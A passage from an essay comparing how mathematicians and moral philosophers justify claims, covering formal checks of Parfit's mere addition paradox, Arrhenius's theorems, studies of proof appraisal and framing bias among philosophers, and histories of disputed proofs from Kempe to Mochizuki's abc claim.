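| Welfare of the best-off person | 10 | 10 | 8 | B is better than A+ |

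Larry Temkin suggested giving up transitivity instead. Parent and Benzmüller tested this in Isabelle by ranking possible worlds. They counted one population as at least as good as another if, among the worlds that contain either of them, some best world contains the first. Isabelle's automatic provers confirmed that the three claims are inconsistent if the ranking is transitive and any two worlds are comparable. With no conditions on the ranking, Nitpick found a model of the three claims with three worlds.

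One world in that model contains both A and A+, because nothing in the code rules this out. The oversight is harmless here because the model still works without the overlap, but only someone who compares the code with Parfit's story would notice it.

Parent and Benzmüller suggest weakening transitivity, rather than abandoning it, so that it forbids only cycles in which every step is an improvement. A could then be better than B, and B better than A+, while A+ and A are equally good. A check with Nitpick confirmed that this is consistent. The position is still uncomfortable, because a planner who held it would pay a little to exchange A+ for B, pay a little more to exchange B for A, and then have no objection to exchanging A for A+, which would leave them where they started with less money.

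The researchers also considered a stronger condition, that "better than" is transitive. If each population occurs in only one world, the contradiction returns, because A would have to be better than A+. Nitpick found models under two of the three definitions of a "best world" they tried, but these models require some population to occur in several worlds that differ in value. So the choice of definition, which few moral philosophers would think to discuss, affects which solutions are available.

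### Arrhenius's theorems

Many people respond to Parfit by saying that adding people with worthwhile lives can make things worse. One way to get this result is to subtract a "critical level" from each person's welfare before summing. With a critical level of 7, A is worth 10 × 3 = 30, A+ is worth 30 − 10 × 3 = 0, and B is worth 20 × 1 = 20. B is then better than A+ and worse than A, as we wanted.

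Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, points out a problem with this approach. Adding ten people at welfare 4 to A lowers its value by 30, but adding one person at welfare −1, whose life is worse than no life at all, lowers it by only 8. So adding that one person would be better than adding ten people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. Averaging has the same problem, since the one person lowers the average only to 9, while the ten lower it to 7.

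His theorem shows that more ingenious formulas will not help. It has three conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If adding some people is bad, then adding a larger number of even worse-off people is at least as bad.
- For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with lives barely worth living.

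Any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies these conditions and depends only on people's welfare implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or the claim that an equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. Treating some populations as incomparable might avoid this result, but Arrhenius doubts that anyone who cares only about welfare has a good reason to do so. Because some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) replaces the requirement to avoid it with a weaker one.

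These proofs can be short. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, reduces one to three steps, which we can follow starting from 10 people at welfare 10:

1. Raise those people to 11 and add many people at welfare 1. This makes things no worse.
2. Bring everyone to welfare 2. If we added enough people in step 1, this makes things no worse, because a few people's losses cannot outweigh gains to any number of worse-off people.
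3. Raise everyone to welfare 3. This makes things better.

If 1,000 added people are enough for step 2, then 1,010 people at welfare 3 are better than 10 people at welfare 10. Thomas notes that step 2 is more plausible if a finite number of tiny losses, each no bigger than the pleasure of a gram of chocolate, can turn an excellent life into a barely worthwhile one. Someone who thinks that no amount of such pleasure adds up to what makes a life excellent can reject step 2.

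Thomas also found a mistake in the proof of Arrhenius's sixth theorem, which Arrhenius considered his best. The theorem compares adding excellent lives to a background population with adding terrible lives and a great many barely worthwhile ones. Arrhenius claimed that a single background population makes the second addition better, however many terrible lives there are and however bad they are. Thomas could prove only that there is such a population for each number and badness of terrible lives, and that population may differ from case to case. The two claims differ in the same way as "some prime is larger than every number" and "every number has a larger prime". A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step.

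Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked version of Arrhenius's theorems. The most closely related result that has one is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, with at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a few modest conditions. Tobias Nipkow formalised it in Isabelle, and complains in *Social Choice Theory in HOL* about missing details and incomplete case distinctions in the published proofs. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), he found no errors in one of these proofs, though one statement in it needed 20 more lines of argument. Another proof had two omissions that prevented him from formalising it as it stood.

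### Which belief to give up

The mere addition paradox shows that logic can correct people's moral views. Someone who holds all three of Parfit's claims and accepts transitivity has made a mistake, and we can show this using only moral beliefs the person already holds. But we cannot say which belief is mistaken, because the table contains a consistent ranking for each claim the person might give up.

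We can sometimes learn more from a contradiction in mathematics. The assumption that every property determines a set is inconsistent by itself, so nobody who accepts ordinary logic can keep it by giving up something else. But logic did not determine what should replace it. Zermelo let a property pick out a set only from the members of an existing set, while Russell sorted objects into levels and allowed a set to contain only objects from the level below. Both approaches avoid the contradiction, and most mathematicians came to prefer Zermelo's because it was easier to work with.

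Kunen's refutation of Reinhardt's axiom is closer to Parfit's paradox, because it depends on the axiom of choice. Most set theorists kept choice and gave up Reinhardt's axiom, but a few study what follows from his axiom without choice. Set theorists use judgment to decide which axiom to keep, as moral philosophers do when they decide whether to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

The judgment was easier for mathematicians because they agreed on what to keep. Any replacement for the inconsistent assumption about sets had to preserve arithmetic and calculus, whereas in population ethics the beliefs people most want to keep are the ones that conflict.

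## Experiments and surveys: how far mathematicians and ethicists agree

Researchers can measure how far mathematicians agree by asking many of them whether the same argument is a proof. Others have given moral cases to professional philosophers. If a mathematician accepts an argument with a false step, we can point to the step and count her answer as a mistake. Nobody can mark a philosopher right or wrong for saying it is permissible to kill one person to save five, so an experimenter can only check whether philosophers answer differently when something irrelevant changes.

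### How mathematicians check a proof

Weber, in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they read arguments in number theory, in which none of them specialised. He presented four of the arguments as students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. He presented another four, harder arguments as papers that a colleague might submit to a journal. One of these was an invalid argument that he had written himself.

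On six of the eight arguments, all the mathematicians who reached a verdict agreed. One mathematician rejected a seventh because its opening lines were awkward, and the other seven accepted it. They seriously disagreed only about the remaining argument, by a student, which went roughly like this: suppose n² = 3x for some whole number x. Then n × n = 3x, so 3 divides n.

The last step works because 3 is prime. The same step would fail for 4, since 4 divides 6 × 6 but does not divide 6. All eight mathematicians saw that a well-known theorem fills the gap, namely that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. Five of them still called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on whether the student's class had already proved the theorem. They all agreed that the gap can be filled, which a proof checker could confirm, but they disagreed about how much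 a student may leave out.

Weber also studied how they judged single steps. In 225 cases, a mathematician read a claim that could reasonably be judged. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20, and could not decide about 6. In the other 77 cases they hesitated and then found a reason to accept the claim:

| Reason for accepting the claim | Cases |
|---|---|
| A short proof of it | 15 |
| An informal argument, without the details | 33 |
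| Examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

One of these claims was that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 is never a perfect square. One mathematician squared an odd number, 2k + 1, and got 4(k² + k) + 1, which always leaves remainder 1. Another found that the remainders of 25, 36, 49 and 64 were all 0 or 1, tried 24², and accepted the claim. A third had to judge a different claim, that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even number a. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on.

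He was right, because 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, and so does every power of 9. But no mathematician would accept a theorem just because it held in one case. Weber suggests that the readers may have seen how to turn their examples into a general argument, or may have wanted only enough confidence to continue reading.

The study was small, and all eight mathematicians worked at one regional university. None spent more than twenty minutes on a proof, whereas a mathematician might spend weeks checking an important one.

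### Which arguments count as proofs

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments: two typical textbook proofs, one argument that relied entirely on a picture, one that relied on a computer, and one that offered only empirical evidence. *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2019) reports that more than 98% accepted the textbook proofs and rejected the empirical argument. The mathematicians were divided on the other two, with 62% calling the computer-assisted proof valid and 39% calling the visual one valid.

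The mathematicians regarded the visual and computer-assisted arguments as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently, so the disagreement is less worrying than it looks from the percentages. Someone may reject a computer-assisted proof because she thinks a person should be able to follow the whole argument, without thinking that the theorem is false or that the program made a mistake.

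Mathematicians can also disagree about more ordinary arguments. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether one argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because someone who rejects an argument usually has a particular objection in mind, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find one.

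The researchers then gave those who had accepted the argument a reason that other mathematicians had offered for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds. They probably understood the objection but did not think it serious enough to make the argument invalid, since we would expect people who had overlooked a mistake to change their verdict when they saw it. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

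The study tested only one argument, so it cannot show how often such disagreements happen. Weber and Czocher found almost no disagreement over typical proofs. Together, the studies suggest that mathematicians share a standard precise enough for most of the proofs they read, but apply it differently when an argument uses an unusual method or leaves out a step that some readers want to see.

Asking whether an informal argument is a proof therefore combines two questions. The first is whether someone could expand it into a formal proof. A computer can confirm this once someone has written out the formal proof. The second is whether the author has written down enough for the audience. Mathematicians who disagree about the second question can agree completely about the first.

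### Who wrote the proof

If mathematicians judged only what was on the page, it would not matter who had written it. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, tested this by showing nine mathematicians three short proofs with some details missing. One of the theorems was that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers, none of them prime. (The proof uses the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, where 101! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 101. The first is divisible by 2, the second by 3, and so on up to 101.)

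The researchers first told the mathematicians that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and most accepted them. When the researchers then said that a student had written the same proofs, the mathematicians became more critical. One admitted that she had read the colleague's version assuming it was correct.

The mathematicians always saw the colleague's version first, so some of the harsher verdicts may have come from reading the proofs a second time. They also had good reason to treat the two authors differently, since a lecturer may leave a gap for students to fill, while a student who leaves the same gap may not know how to fill it.

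The mathematicians in Weber's study described similar habits. Six of the eight said they would not check a mathematician's proof in the same way as a student's. One said that he often doesn't read the proofs in papers in his own field, and that if he is convinced a result is true, he can believe it, in which case he is trusting the author without verifying the proof.

### Beautiful proofs and explanatory proofs

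Mathematicians also call proofs elegant, deep or explanatory, and there is no procedure for checking whether these descriptions are right. Inglis and Aberdein (*Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, 2014) asked 112 mathematicians about a famous proof that, in any finite set of points not all on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

The proof considers every pairing of a line through at least two of the points with a point not on that line, and chooses a pair with the smallest distance between them. If the chosen line contained three of the points, at least two of them would lie on the same side of the foot of the perpendicular from the chosen point, counting the foot as part of both sides. Now consider a new line from the chosen point to whichever of those two is farther from the foot. The nearer one is closer to this new line than the chosen point is to the original line, which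 contradicts the choice. So the original line contains exactly two of the points.

The proof comes from a book of proofs its editors regard as perfect, and they call this one "simply the best". The mathematicians rated how well 20 adjectives, such as "ingenious", "dense" and "useful", described it. The researchers combined the ratings into scores for beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness, and found wide disagreement on all four. On beauty, 60.4% of the mathematicians scored the proof below the middle of the scale and 31.5% above it. Neither career stage nor whether they worked in pure or applied mathematics predicted their scores.

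Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 38 mathematicians to compare how well several proofs of the same theorem explained it, and found extremely high agreement. The difference may come from the method. Inglis and Aberdein asked about a single proof, whereas two people comparing proofs can agree about which explains more even if one of them gives high scores to nearly everything and the other rarely does. But people might also agree more about explanation than about beauty, and we cannot tell from these two studies which difference matters more.

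### Philosophers and the order of cases

In a pair of well-known cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Many people think it is permissible to turn the trolley but not to push the man. Some philosophers defend this with the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it as a means.

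People who judge the footbridge case first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly afterwards. The order of the cases is irrelevant to whether either act is wrong, so it shouldn't affect their judgments. We might hope that training in philosophy protects people from this effect.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested this hope in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They recruited over 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, along with larger groups of other academics and of people outside universities. They varied the order of cases about double effect, the difference between doing and allowing harm, and *moral luck* (whether an act is worse when it happens to turn out badly). The order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers said they accepted afterwards.

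In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman used the trolley problem again and added one devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Suppose a disease will kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the first programme, but if it is described as one under which 400 people will die, which is the same outcome, they tend to prefer the gamble. The philosophers were as susceptible to this change in wording as other academics. They did no better when the researchers made them wait and think about other ways of describing the case. Nor did those who said they specialised in the issue or had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

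Each person saw the cases in one order, so the experiments show that some people would have answered differently in another order, but not which people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of philosophers approve of turning the trolley when they judge that case first and 50% approve when they judge it second. Then at least 20% would have given a different answer in the other order. If the question has one right answer, those people are wrong in one order or the other, but the experiments cannot show which order produces more right answers. Anyone who collected philosophers' verdicts as labels for training a program would have to choose an order without knowing this.

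### How serious is the problem?

Regina Rini argues in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015) that the experiments were not a fair test, because philosophers already knew the cases and principles and most other participants did not. A philosopher who partly remembers her earlier view of a trolley case is not judging it afresh, so the two groups faced different tasks. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose familiar cases partly because philosophers should have had stable views about them, and it would be odd if years of thinking about a case made expertise harder to detect.

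A second reply is that an effect can be real without changing most people's judgments. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), Joanna Demaree-Cotton argues that what matters is how likely someone's judgment is to depend on wording or order. She concludes that the evidence makes moral intuitions look much more reliable than critics had supposed. This answers the charge that such judgments are worthless, but it does not show that they are accurate, because a person whose answer never changes might always be wrong.

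In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases, but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. So training may help a little, though much less than we would expect if ethicists could check moral judgments as reliably as mathematicians check routine proofs.

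The experiment with colleagues and students suggests that mathematicians can be biased too. But if a mathematician trusts a proof too readily because a friend wrote it, she or anyone else can correct for this by working through the doubtful step. A philosopher who learns that the order of the cases affected her judgments can reconsider the cases, but only with the same kind of judgment that went wrong the first time.

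### What philosophers believe

Surveys can show how far philosophers agree when nobody is trying to mislead them. David Bourget and David Chalmers report the largest in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). In 2020 they put about 100 questions to philosophers, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries, and nearly 1,800 took part. The table gives the approximate percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rest gave other replies, such as "undecided" or "the question is unclear".

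| Question | More common answer | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are there moral facts? | Moral realism, 62% | Anti-realism, 26% |
| Are there abstract objects, such as numbers? | No, 42% | Yes, 38% |
| Should you turn the trolley? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Should you push the man off the footbridge? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |

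Philosophers are much more willing to believe in moral facts than in numbers, which may surprise people who think mathematics is more certain than ethics. But the two questions are not equivalent. Some philosophers who reject abstract objects still think that 119 is not prime, because they interpret arithmetic in a way that does not require such objects. And some who call themselves moral realists may mean it only in T. M. Scanlon's sense, which requires much less than most realists' views do.

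The survey also asked whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value, which Hamkins denies, and neither answer had a majority.

If a question has exactly one right answer, the size of the minority sets a lower limit on how many people are mistaken. For the footbridge, at least 22% of the philosophers are wrong. For the typical proofs in Weber and Czocher's study, the minimum is less than 2%. This reasoning sets no upper limit in either case, since everyone could be wrong.

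The philosophers disagree more about general theories than about the particular cases those theories are supposed to explain, as mathematicians disagree more about axioms than about calculus. Roughly 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favoured theories like Kant's and 31% favoured judging acts by their results, with some people choosing more than one. If only one of these theories is right, most philosophers have not accepted it. The particular cases are still far more disputed than anything in calculus, since 13% of philosophers reject the common view of early abortion.

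### Do ordinary people think morality is factual?

In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave students statements about science, ethics, social customs and taste, told them that someone else disagreed with their answers, and asked whether one of the two people must be mistaken. The students treated ethical statements as nearly as factual as scientific ones, and as much more factual than statements about custom or taste. They treated the claim that it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday as factual, but were much less inclined to treat claims about abortion that way.

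Some of these answers may not reflect what people think about moral truth. A student who says that two people can disagree about abortion without either being mistaken may think there is no fact about it, or she may be imagining different circumstances or being polite about a question she finds hard. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright tried to avoid such misunderstandings in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), and most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. So people's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask, and neither study gives realists or their opponents firm support.

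In a later paper, Goodwin and Darley also found that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they believe most others agree with it. Whether they are right to do so depends on why people agree.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose everybody in a group accepts some claim. How strongly this supports the claim depends on the ratio

P(they agree, given that the claim is true) / P(they agree, given that it is false).

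If the ratio is large, the agreement is strong evidence. If the members learned the claim from the same teacher and would have believed it whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and their agreement is no evidence, however many of them there are.

For routine proofs the ratio is usually large. If a textbook proof contained a false step, some reader would probably try to fill in the details and fail. Weber's mathematicians succeeded in the 15 cases where they worked out a short proof of their own. Mathematicians share their training, and some who accepted the textbook proofs may have recognised them. But training does not fully explain the agreement, because someone with different training, or a computer program, can check the steps.

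Training probably does explain the agreement that Davies and colleagues found among mathematicians. They asked 45 mathematicians and 130 students to say in 40 words or fewer what mathematicians mean by "proof". Then 29 mathematicians compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one each time. The researchers repeatedly split the judges into two halves and compared the rankings that each half produced. The typical correlation was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For ten judges who had not studied mathematics after the age of 16, it was 0.39. No observation or calculation shows that one 40-word answer is better than another, so the mathematicians' agreement most likely reflects what they learned to value in their profession.

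Agreement among moral philosophers could be of either kind. Most respondents to the 2020 survey had read the same authors and discussed the same cases. If philosophers from very different traditions reached the same verdict about the footbridge, that would be better evidence, because shared training could not explain it. Even then, Street could reply that evolution explains the verdict.

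## Case histories: errors and disputes in proofs checked by people

Research proofs are harder to check than textbook proofs. A new proof may run to hundreds of pages that only a few people can follow, and mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they have never read. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

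### What referees check

Before a journal publishes a proof, an editor asks another mathematician, the referee, to read it. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them journal editors, and collected about 100 referees' reports. Editors usually ask only one person to check correctness because the work is slow. Interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, and sometimes 50 hours or more.

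Referees rarely read proofs line by line. They look for the main steps and may skip the author's argument for any step they could prove themselves by familiar methods. They spend their time on steps they would not know how to prove and on anything that looks suspicious. They are less careful with authors who have a good record, unless the author has moved into an unfamiliar area.

Referees seldom find a plain mistake. More often they reach a step they cannot follow and ask the author to explain it. The author usually can, but occasionally withdraws the paper. Some referees do much less. When Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed 13 editors, only half expected referees to check every detail. An editor in Greiffenhagen's study admitted to "grudgingly" publishing most papers whose referee reports were too thin.

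Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 book in which Maurice Lecat identified 500 errors in published proofs, by 330 mathematicians. Most of the editors thought that mathematicians would eventually find the mistakes in important papers. This is plausible, since more people read important papers, but nobody knows how many errors remain in papers with few readers.

### How a theorem earns trust

In a 1979 paper on proof as a social process, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis described how mathematicians explain a newly published proof to each other, simplify it, and use the theorem in their own work. If the theorem is false, somebody who uses it may derive a result that conflicts with something already known. A theorem that survives years of this treatment is probably true.

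De Millo and his colleagues used this description to argue against formally proving that computer programs work correctly. They argued that such proofs would never go through the same process because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to discuss. This objection looks weaker now that a kernel can check a proof nobody reads. But their description of how people come to trust informal proofs fits what the editors told Greiffenhagen.

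The geometer William Thurston explained in a 1994 essay why checking proofs depends so much on personal contact. An idea that one specialist can explain to another in a few minutes of conversation may take an hour in a lecture and days to learn from a paper. He had seen this in the 1970s, when he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians left the subject, partly because his papers did not convey how he thought about it. He believed mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal arguments.

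If Thurston is right, we should expect that readers who understand the idea behind a proof can often repair a faulty step without effort, but that readers who share a misleading picture will all miss the same mistake.

Many philosophers hold the Standard View, according to which an informal proof is correct if someone could turn it into a formal one. *Epistemic Value of Proof* objects that being correct in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable as a source of knowledge. A formalizable argument might be so obscure that nobody learns anything from it, while a failed proof might teach mathematicians a great deal. The Standard View could still be right about correctness, but knowing that a proof is correct is different from knowing why the theorem is true, and a formal proof may provide only the first.

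### Kempe and the four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a shared border have different colours. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879. He started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. His method was to remove that country, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and then put the country back and colour it. The last step is difficult only if the country's neighbours already use all four colours.

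Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Starting from the red neighbour, we find every country we can reach by passing only through red and blue countries. If the blue neighbour is not among them, we can swap red and blue in all of them. The red neighbour becomes blue, which leaves red free for the missing country.

If they do include the blue neighbour, a chain of red and blue countries forms a loop with the missing country and separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. No chain of green and yellow countries can cross this loop, so we can instead swap green and yellow, starting from the green neighbour.

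In his proof of the four colour theorem, Kempe sometimes needed two colour swaps to deal with a country that had five neighbours. Either swap works alone, but one can break the loop that the other relies on. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which making both swaps fails, and anyone could check this by following Kempe's instructions on the map. Kempe accepted the error and told the London Mathematical Society that he could not repair the proof.

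Mathematicians had accepted Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before Heawood found the mistake, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Heawood still used the part that worked to prove that five colours are always enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used Kempe's chains in their computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, completed in 1976.

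### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. Thurston wrote in his essay that experts quickly came to believe the proof because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details.

Greiffenhagen cites an account of how two referees spent a summer on the proof and emailed Wiles questions every day. He answered most of them easily, but Nick Katz asked about a step that needed an upper limit on the size of a certain group, and the construction meant to provide it turned out to be incomplete. Wiles acknowledged the problem publicly in December 1993.

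In September 1994, while working with his former student Richard Taylor, Andrew Wiles saw that he could avoid the gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by returning to a method he had abandoned. The corrected proof appeared in 1995 in two papers, one of them written with Taylor. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026), a report on the formal proof that Anthropic announced in September 2026, says the repair took a year.

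The experts who believed Wiles in 1993 were right about the theorem, but they did not yet have a proof of it. Wiles saw for himself that a step was missing after he tried and failed to answer Katz.

### Voevodsky's mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described his own errors in a 2014 essay. One was in a 1993 paper that several groups of mathematicians had studied and used. He discovered that a key lemma was false as stated only when he lectured on the paper in 1999 and 2000, with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking every step. He then proved a weaker lemma that was good enough for his purposes. People who used the paper had not noticed the mistake because the theorems they took from it were true.

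The other error lasted longer. Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about shapes and the paths inside them. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem was false, based on a counterexample he had found. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky believed the theorem until autumn 2013.

Voevodsky gave two reasons why this took fifteen years. Simpson could not say which step of the proof was wrong, so the mistake could equally have been in his own paper. Voevodsky and Kapranov also had strong reputations, so others were less inclined to check. Voevodsky became convinced that mathematicians needed computers to check their proofs, and he spent much of the rest of his life developing foundations that would make this easier.

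### Hales and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid that greengrocers use for oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined roughly 300 pages of text with computer programs and about three gigabytes of data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the proof anyway.

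No referee had pointed to a mistake in Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, and mathematicians generally thought the theorem was true. Hales still wanted a complete formal proof, so in 2003 he started a project to write one, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the conjecture among formalized theorems, along with the four colour theorem, and says he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability.

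The number theorist Peter Scholze had a similar worry about a theorem of his own. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, he became obsessed with the proof in 2019 and still had "some small lingering doubts" when he challenged people to formalize it in 2020. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized it in Lean with only minor corrections.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The *abc* conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c and no common factor. The number r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, r is 2 × 11 × 3 × 5 = 330, which is much larger than c. For 5 + 27 = 32, r is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30, which is smaller than c. The conjecture is that such exceptions are rare, in the sense that for every ε > 0, only finitely many of these sums have c > r¹⁺ᵋ.

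In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Kyoto, claimed to have proved the abc conjecture. His four papers introduced a difficult new theory called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified version of the idea. Raising numbers to the Nth power preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25 and 2² + 3² is 13. Mochizuki uses this power map to join two copies of a number system, then tries to recover part of the addition in one copy from what the two have in common.

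Let h be the height of a number, which is a logarithmic measure of its size. Raising the number to the Nth power multiplies its height by N. Mochizuki claims that his method can show that the two heights differ by at most a small error e. Then Nh ≤ h + e, so h ≤ e/(N − 1), which limits how large the number can be. In the full theory, a limit of this kind leads to the *abc* conjecture.

The crucial comparison is in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in Kyoto in March 2018 and reported afterwards that this step fails. They argued that most of the separate copies are unnecessary, and that if we identify them consistently, we can compare the heights only by allowing an error so large that the inequality no longer limits anything. Mochizuki replied that their simplified version left out distinctions his proof depends on.

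Scholze stated the objection more bluntly in a comment on *Latest on abc* (2020), a post on the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit's blog. One of the maps in the theory does not respect addition, and Mochizuki's remedy is to consider the number systems on either side only up to certain relabellings. But relabelling a number system produces an equivalent one, he argued, so the map still does not respect addition.

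In April 2020 two of Mochizuki's colleagues announced that the institute's journal would publish the papers. Mochizuki was its chief editor, although the journal said he had taken no part in the decision. Woit thought it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. The papers came out in 2021, and opinion hardly changed.

Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, disagrees with both sides. He thinks Mochizuki's proof is incomplete because it needs many different versions of a certain structure and never establishes that they exist. He also thinks Scholze and Stix were wrong to argue that these versions cannot exist, and claims to have constructed them himself.

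### The attempt to formalize the disputed step

ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (March 2026) introduced a group of researchers from Japan, the Netherlands and Canada, led by Fumiharu Kato, who want to check the theory in Lean. They have to understand the disputed step before they can write it in Lean, and they do not understand it yet.

ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises the project's July interim report. Many project members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11 in Mochizuki's papers. The papers describe two calculations of the same quantity as "tautologically equivalent" without clearly explaining why. The group suspended judgment on whether Mochizuki has proved the abc conjecture, because the problem might be a gap in the proof or their own lack of understanding.

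The report agrees only partly with Scholze and Stix, according to passages a reader quoted in a comment on Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026). The group agrees that the comparison Scholze and Stix described fails, and that repairing it would make the inequality too weak to prove the conjecture. But it thinks Mochizuki's argument relies on a different comparison, which is "not manifestly false" and which the group cannot prove. Woit, who describes his opinion as a non-expert's, says the result is the same. Critics asked for an argument at this point in 2018, nobody has supplied one, and so the journal published a proof with a gap.

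Mochizuki is also working in Lean, though he thinks the logic of the disputed step is simple. In his view, other mathematicians will not study the theory until they have a clear summary that convinces them it is right, and they cannot understand any summary until they have studied the theory. He hopes that code a machine can check in a fraction of a second will break this circle. In April 2026 he reported that his group had written a skeleton of the last part of the step, but that it was not ready for release.

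The dispute may continue even if Lean accepts this skeleton. Mochizuki has divided the step by introducing an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", and the skeleton covers only the part after it. Critics would want to see how he derives the intermediate result from Theorem 3.11, and to check that the objects defined in the code are the ones in his papers.

Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most specialists regard the conjecture as open and that hardly any want to discuss it any more. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician at Kyoto, describes the problem as partly social and is organising a research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring the two sides back into contact.

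### Why this dispute lasted

Most errors in proofs cause much less trouble. A sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Kempe and Wiles accepted the objections to their proofs as soon as they understood them.

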